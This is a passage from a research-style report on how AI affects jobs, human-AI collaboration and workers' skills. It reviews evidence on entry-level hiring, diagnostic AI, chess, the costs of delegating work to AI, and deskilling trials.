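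Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the age difference to AI being better at knowledge people can write down and teach in a classroom than at knowledge they acquire through practice. Consistent with this, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on practical knowledge. The corresponding result for classroom knowledge and young workers is weaker because it loses statistical significance after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs.

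### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Other changes were affecting the labour market as AI spread. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, and many offices kept remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how young workers' employment changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for several of these factors. They used firms with records going back to 2018.

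| Adjustment | Gap between most and least exposed occupations, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap in entry-level hiring. Occupations such as construction are sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect overall employment but argue that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

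Over-hiring explains part of the longer history. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, but the reversal was complete by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Still, the trouble in these occupations started too early for generative AI to be the only cause, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues.

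Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, which could mean that employers want fewer new graduates generally, or that the pandemic left recent ones less well prepared. It could also mean that AI replaces the kind of knowledge graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. These possibilities are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. Still, education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because exposed occupations with few graduates have also lost young workers while similar unexposed ones have gained them.

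Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link.

### How widespread is the decline?

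ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm, and its sample over-represents exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 per cent in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 per cent. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations.

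Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, such as start-ups. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole economy, even if it is accurate for the firms it covers.

Other American data mostly point the same way, but less strongly. A 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker finds a similar pattern by age and industry in government records of hiring. Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, according to the trade publication TechInformed. People Matters, a human-resources news outlet, reports that they also found 22- to 25-year-olds had become about 14 per cent less likely than in 2022 to start jobs in those occupations. The two results are compatible, because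 someone who can't get an exposed job may take a different one or return to education. In California, Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that layoffs had risen among exposed graduates, which the ADP records don't show.

The main evidence against a large early effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, collected in 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. It compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged their use with those that didn't. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time, which helps to explain why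 so little changed.

This is a more direct test than comparing exposed and unexposed occupations, since Humlum and Vestergaard knew who was using AI. But if competition from AI-using firms reduces hiring across an occupation, comparing adopters with others won't detect it. The surveys also predate agents that can do long pieces of work alone, and employers in Denmark may have responded differently from those in the United States. The Danish results are good evidence that early chatbots did little to the pay of people already in work, but they don't establish what has happened to new hires in the United States since.

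### AI's share of the blame

AI is probably one reason large American firms hire fewer young people for office jobs exposed to it. The hiring gap has kept growing years after interest rates and the pandemic boom should have stopped adding to it, and it is largest in the states where people use Claude most. How much AI contributes is far less certain, because adjusting for other differences cuts the estimate by more than half, and no one has yet found a way to compare otherwise similar beginners in occupations with and without AI.

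Under the task model, new expert work could offset job losses, so even a reliable estimate of the jobs lost wouldn't show the net effect on jobs. About 14 per cent of the Singaporean firms piloting or using AI had created AI-related jobs, but the survey doesn't show how many or what they pay. Usage logs are little help in identifying new kinds of work. Anthropic matches each conversation to a catalogue of tasks that people already do, so its reports would count the first people in a new specialty as doing an old one.

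## Will people still add value as AI improves?

People usually do better work with AI than without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them did better alone. As AI improves, people will find it harder to add value by checking its answers, and their role will depend more on having knowledge, tasks or responsibilities that the AI does not.

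### Beating the person or beating both

Human-AI synergy means a person and an AI together do better than either could alone. Suppose a doctor gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right, an AI gets 80 per cent right, and the doctor gets 75 per cent right with the AI's help. The AI has helped the doctor, but this isn't synergy because the AI is more accurate alone. Researchers who compared only the doctor's results with and without AI would still report a success.

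*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main review of earlier AI systems, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different kinds of task could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would lift an average person above about 74 per cent of unaided people. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

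The shortfall was 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but when they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did 0.19 better than either alone. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance because only 34 results concerned them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final say.

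### Knowing when to overrule the AI

It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the pairs beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, the pairs fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment, people did different tasks with equally accurate AI systems:

| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
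| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. The bird-watchers overruled the AI at the right moments, while the people reading hotel reviews would have done better by always accepting its answer.

A little algebra shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a fraction a of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction f of its mistakes but also spoils a fraction s of its right answers. The reviewer improves the result only if

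f × (1 − a) > s × a

For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's mistakes, this gives:

| AI's accuracy | Most the reviewer can add | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5 points | 18% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 0.5% |

As AI improves, a human reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Improving accuracy by half a percentage point can still justify paying a reviewer if each mistake might kill someone, but the reviewer has to be very good.

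### What newer studies show

The 2024 review covered few generative systems, the kind that produce text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on these systems, read them and extract the figures. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded.

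The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so synergy hasn't clearly become rarer. There is also no sign that more capable AI has made synergy common. These averages cover very different tasks, and only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have made errors these checks missed.

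The new review also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear gain. The newer finding is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it is consistent with the algebra, because people who do a separate part can't replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones. They add value as long as they do their part better than the AI would.

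### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Some of the largest gaps between AI and professionals are in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work on a case together, like a panel of doctors. The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the doctor or AI starts with little information and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model provides the information they request from the case file.

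EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83 per cent of the difficult cases right, while generalist physicians got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The gap was smaller in another study of emergency diagnosis, described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model scored 67 per cent and physicians 55 per cent.

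The AI's lead depends partly on the conditions the doctors worked under. In the 2025 version they scored about 20 per cent, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Even in the 2026 study they worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer many such cases to specialists.

The reported results don't cover physicians using MAI-DxO, so they don't show whether a doctor using it would do better than the AI alone. Microsoft's planned hospital study won't show this either if, as EconoTimes reports, it compares the AI's assessments with those that physicians reach independently. If an AI is right 83 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrected one in five of its mistakes would raise accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, but wrongly overruling about 4 per cent of its correct answers would cancel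 that gain.

An older randomised trial did test doctors who used AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Those physicians scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for physicians with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors have had more practice with AI since then, but AI has also improved.

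### Chess

In chess, partnerships between people and computers worked for a time and then stopped being useful. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

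In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to have the computers examine and which answers to believe. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than chess skill or computing power.

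Skill at working with chess programs was valuable for a decade or two, until the programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was more likely to make the move worse than better. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

The analogy between chess and work has limits. The rules of chess fix the goal, while an architect has to find out what the client wants. A chess program also has the whole position, but an AI at work may have no record that a supplier is unreliable or that a patient hasn't been taking her pills. Programmers could improve chess programs through millions of practice games, each with a clear result, but few jobs offer such fast, exact feedback. These differences suggest that people will remain useful for longer in most jobs than they did in chess. But the differences may shrink, because clients can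 explain what they want to an AI and companies can give it more information.

### Does automation need a near-flawless machine?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement, largely because it makes mistakes. They argue that an automation tool "must deliver near-flawless performance almost all the time", since nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up numbers or a robot surgeon that failed during an operation. A collaborator can be much less reliable and still be useful, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it can't make a diagnosis.

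This is right for work that no one checks and for work where mistakes are very costly. For other work, the standard can be surprisingly low. Suppose a researcher can do a task in t hours. She can instead give it to an AI that succeeds with probability p, then spend c hours checking the result. If the AI has failed, she does the task herself. Delegating takes c + (1 − p) × t hours on average, which saves time if

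c < p × t

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At that rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if checking the result takes less than about 1.4 hours. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends 2.1 hours on average instead of 3, including the time spent redoing failed tasks, even though the AI fails more often than it succeeds. In March, when the success rate was 23 per cent, checking had to take less than about 0.7 hours.

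The rule leaves out the time needed to write instructions and the price of the AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In this example the researcher saves about 0.9 hours, so if her time costs $200 an hour, the attempt has to cost less than about $176 to be worthwhile. The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code to serve models.

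Undetected errors matter more. Suppose the researcher misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later costs her employer L hours of work. With a success rate of 46 per cent and a three-hour task, the limit on checking time becomes

c < 1.38 − 0.054 × (L − 3)

| Cost of a missed failure | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 hours | 60 minutes |
| 20 hours | 28 minutes |
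| 30 hours | None |

If a missed failure loses the researcher more than about 29 hours, delegating wastes time even when the check is instant. This calculation assumes she never makes mistakes of her own, so it somewhat understates the benefit of delegating. It also assumes she stays good at checking, which may not last if AI takes over the work that keeps her in practice.

By the same reasoning, an employer would keep paying for checks until the AI is nearly flawless. If a half-hour check catches nine failures in ten and a missed failure wastes 20 hours, checking is worthwhile until the AI succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. If a missed failure wastes 200 hours, the threshold is about 99.7 per cent. But the AI can take over most of the work long before that. At a success rate of 90 per cent, checking a three-hour task and occasionally redoing it takes 0.8 hours on average, so one person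 can do the work of almost four, and whether the other three keep their jobs depends on demand.

Acemoglu's experience also suggests that imperfect automation can be useful. After a repetitive strain injury to both arms in 1997, he began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was about 95 per cent accurate. He had to check for mistakes that could reverse a sentence's meaning, but the program did the typing and he kept working.

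An AI collaborator also differs from a stethoscope in that it offers conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often accept an AI's suggestion without looking further, and at other times ignore good advice because they distrust machines. The collaborator can make some mistakes, as long as its user can tell when it is wrong.

### A forecast of 5 per cent and a score of 41 per cent

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would replace no more than 5 per cent of the work people do within ten years. He returned to this forecast in July 2026 in the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s. These make up about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy. Judging by the spread of electricity, computers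 and computer vision, he expected firms to automate about a quarter of that within ten years:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Results on the Remote Labor Index seem very different. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents could complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

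The index measures what AI can do when given a complete project, while Acemoglu's forecast concerns how much work firms will hand over to AI across the whole economy, including nursing, construction and driving. Remote freelance projects are among the easiest work to give to AI because the client has already separated them from other work and described what to deliver. An AI could therefore complete every project in the index and still replace only a small part of all work.

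Still, a score of 41.3 per cent is high enough to change what clients do. Under the delegation rule, a 20-hour project is worth trying with AI first if the client can judge the result in less than about 8 hours. Judging a logo or a short video takes minutes. If clients hired freelancers only when the AI failed, and commissioned no more projects than before, freelancers would lose about two-fifths of this work.

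The rise also suggests that the first number in Acemoglu's calculation, the share of work AI could automate, may be too low. He expected AI to automate simple office tasks before complex cognitive work, and he acknowledges that models have improved faster than he and many others expected. If AI could automate 40 per cent of work and firms still automated a quarter of that within the decade, his forecast would double to 10 per cent. If they automated half, it would be 20 per cent.

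His case now depends mainly on slow adoption, which has some historical support. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but even in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. Acemoglu adds that engineers spend a lot of time fixing AI-written code, and that radiologists have struggled to combine their expertise with AI tools. The radiologists' difficulty suggests that gains from AI will be slow, but it also weakens his case for collaboration. He argues that people and AI should complement each other because they think differently: people learn from a few examples, from experiments and from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. These differences make synergy possible, but the people who read hotel reviews with an AI didn't achieve it.

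### What could keep people valuable?

Some of what keeps people useful depends on the present limits of AI, and some depends on law, prices or what customers want.

Local knowledge includes everything a worker knows that no one has written down, such as which machine overheats in summer or which client dislikes surprises. An AI may lack this information however well it reasons. But companies can record more of it with cameras, sensors and meeting transcripts, and give their AI access to the data. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, by Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), describes poor data and software designed for human users as obstacles that firms can remove by investing. Workers' local knowledge will stay valuable longest where circumstances change faster than anyone records them, or where people will confide only in someone they trust.

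People can add value by taking responsibility for work, as when an accountant signs an audit. This depends less on what AI can do, because software can't lose a licence or go to prison. Rothschild and colleagues think most firms will keep AI agents in assisting or advisory roles until monitoring, liability rules and ways of dealing with failures become routine. If an insurer or an AI company agreed to pay for mistakes, many clients might no longer need a professional to take responsibility. Even where the law requires a person's signature, one person may be able to sign for far more work than before. If that person can't tell good work from bad, the signature establishes who is to blame but doesn't improve the work.

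People's advantage in physical work depends heavily on the current limits of robots and AI. Acemoglu expects that developing flexible robots and AI that understands how objects behave in space will take time. Until then, an electrician has an advantage over an AI that knows more about wiring but can't reach behind a wall. Robots also cost money to build and maintain, so people could keep some physical jobs even after robots can do them.

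People can keep other work in the same way, by costing less than AI, even if AI does the work better. But employers can switch to AI, which limits what they will pay people, and that limit falls whenever AI gets cheaper.

People can go on preferring humans for some work no matter how much AI improves. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades, but spectators still follow human players, and human tournaments ban computer help. Few players make a living from this, though, because each can entertain millions. Care and teaching could employ many more people, since each carer or teacher can attend to far fewer people.

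This preference is often hard to tell from doubts about the technology. Acemoglu thinks society won't readily let AI take over air traffic control, mental health treatment or the running of companies. Passengers probably want human controllers because they think humans are safer, so a long safety record for automated control could change their minds. A therapy patient, however, may want another person to understand what she is going through, and a more accurate machine wouldn't give her that.

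## Do workers keep their skills when AI helps them?

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they have the skill to spot them, and relying on AI can leave them with less of that skill. In randomised trials, beginners who let AI do an unfamiliar task tend to learn less from it. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is much weaker. How people use the AI seems to matter a lot, but in most studies people chose their own method, so it is hard to separate the method's effect from differences between the people who chose it.

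### Losing a skill, never learning it, and trying less hard

A worker can lose a skill she once had, fail to acquire one she would otherwise have learned, or keep the skill but give up sooner when working without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the first of these, when the loss comes from long disuse. That loss is the easiest of the three to notice, because people do worse than they used to, and in principle the easiest to repair, by bringing back the practice. If a beginner never learns a skill, her employer has no earlier performance to compare with and may not find out until the AI fails.

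*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a broader definition that covers both cases:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance at the same point without ever having used AI

A negative skilling effect means deskilling and a positive one means upskilling. Suppose a trainee gets 50 per cent of her cases right when she starts and 60 per cent right after a year with AI, but would have reached 70 per cent without it. Her skilling effect is −10 percentage points, even though she has improved. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same trainee, so researchers need a comparison group, ideally one they pick at random. Comparing people before and after they get AI can mislead, since beginners improve with time anyway and experts' results can fall for other reasons.

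### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of experts getting worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It turned on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent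 of 648. The six-point drop is unlikely to be chance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and for more than a third of patients they didn't know the reason for the examination. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, from 39.7 to about 28 per cent, as would happen if that centre's autumn rate had been unusually high by chance.

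With AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed on their own a few months before, although this difference could be chance. This figure is the hardest to reconcile with simple deskilling, which could explain it only if the doctors lost more than the AI added. A change in patients or workload could also explain it, because it would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues take the deskilling explanation seriously. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

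*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections to the study, including that two related measures did not fall significantly. But one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, in line with the fall in the detection rate, though the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half.

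Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other changes over time as causes by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months, but that argument applies equally to skill loss from AI. They suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the system was off. That would be a loss of effort more than of ability, and it might reverse quickly.

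A Norwegian trial is consistent with this interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

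| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had clearly changed. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may not have lost skill in the first place, because AI didn't measurably help them and they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they had gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, and a few did hardly any examinations after giving up the AI.

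AI might even help beginners learn this skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with such a system did better in their later independent work than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, but the result is plausible because the system marks a spot and leaves trainees to examine it, so they may see more adenomas than they would alone.

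*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The longest workplace case involves accountants who had relied on ordinary automation software for more than a decade. When they lost it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* This is stronger evidence of forgetting than the Polish study, because the software had taken over these tasks entirely, while the Polish doctors still did colonoscopies every week.

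### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether using AI keeps working programmers from acquiring new skills. They asked 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once, to complete two tasks with it. The developers had up to 35 minutes and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

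Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The "17%" in headlines is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the AI users scored about a quarter lower than the other group. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be chance. AI did help some developers finish the work, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished.

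The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI, and had to understand Trio to fix some of them. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned by working through these errors. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from typing.

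The trial shows that people learned less in one session, not that they lost skills they already had. More than half of them had been programming for at least seven years, so experienced workers can also learn less with AI whenever their job requires something new. But the participants had little reason to learn Trio. They were paid a flat fee, told to work as fast as they could, and quizzed straight afterwards. A developer who needed the library for her job would use it again the next day. However, Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to impair learning more than this chatbot did, because agents leave even less for the user to do.

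Employers who want staff to practise without AI may struggle to enforce this. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, 35 per cent and then 25 per cent of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, the second group despite explicit warnings.

### Giving up sooner

People may also become less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers. The second trial repeated this with better controls,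 and the third used reading comprehension.

| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the people left in the comparison group were better at math. In the second trial, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

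In each trial, the extra skipping is only about half as large as the shortfall in solved problems, so even if AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, they must also have made more mistakes on the rest. A likely reason is lack of practice. People without AI had just worked through the earlier problems, seeing the right answer whenever they went wrong, while many AI users had only copied solutions. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to do fractions, so these trials show a mixture of missed practice and lower persistence rather than lost skill.

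Liu and colleagues think that once people get used to instant answers, working alone feels like more effort. That would be worrying if it built up over years, but they tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Participants also earned a flat fee and lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, so they had less reason to persist than an accountant who would have to explain skipping part of a client's tax return.

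### Explanations and answers

In the second fractions trial, 61 per cent of the people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the people who never had AI.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The groups had similar scores on three easy fraction problems beforehand, but that test may have missed differences between them. The 37 people who reported ignoring the AI altogether solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for the comparison group. Both groups had worked unaided, so AI can't easily explain the 12-point difference. People who turn down an easy answer are probably more able or more determined in ways the first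 test didn't measure, and the same may be true of those who ask for hints.

Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split when they watched recordings of the developers. Four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average without AI. Two had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86 per cent. Four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and again the developers had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

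*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, varied the cost of asking for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Their later results were more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked.

AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, they scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. About a week later, when no one could use AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their unaided essays were also clearer and more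 relevant to the question, although the gain in overall quality could be due to chance.

The two economists then used chat logs to separate students who asked the AI for explanations from those who had it write for them. The table shows each group's results relative to students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test straight after | Test a week later |
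|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote text | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| AI explained | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays with it, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. Those who asked AI for explanations gained almost nothing at first. They seemed to write better a week later, but that gain of 0.22 is not statistically significant. As in the other studies, the students chose how to use AI.

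The students' circumstances may explain why they learned more with AI while the developers learned less. The students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn. They also had a fixed amount of time, and those using AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. The developers were trying to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes caution that many people outside a laboratory use AI to save time, and they might not see the same gains as the students. The quarter of students with the lowest grades also gained very little.

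Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues that tested whether the design of an AI tool affects learning. The researchers assigned 839 Turkish secondary-school pupils to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of direct answers, or with no AI. Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam than pupils without AI. Liu and colleagues note that the version with hints avoided part of this harm. Because the researchers chose the groups, differences in the pupils' determination can't explain the result.

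But withholding answers doesn't guarantee that people learn. In another trial, 275 students did an exercise with ChatGPT, with a tutoring system called Iris, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI. Overall, there is good evidence that an assistant that gives answers can reduce learning, and that a different design can limit the damage. There is less consistent evidence that a well-designed assistant builds more skill than ordinary practice, although the average gain across the 13 experiments Contractor and Reyes reviewed was a modest 0.18 standard deviations.

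### From a short task to a career

These trials were all much shorter than a career. They are good evidence that people learn little from a task they hand over to AI, but we can infer little from them about how much skill a worker will lack after five years. The damage could build up as beginners miss more lessons. It could also fade, because workers meet the same problems repeatedly, have colleagues to learn from and usually care whether they are good at their jobs.

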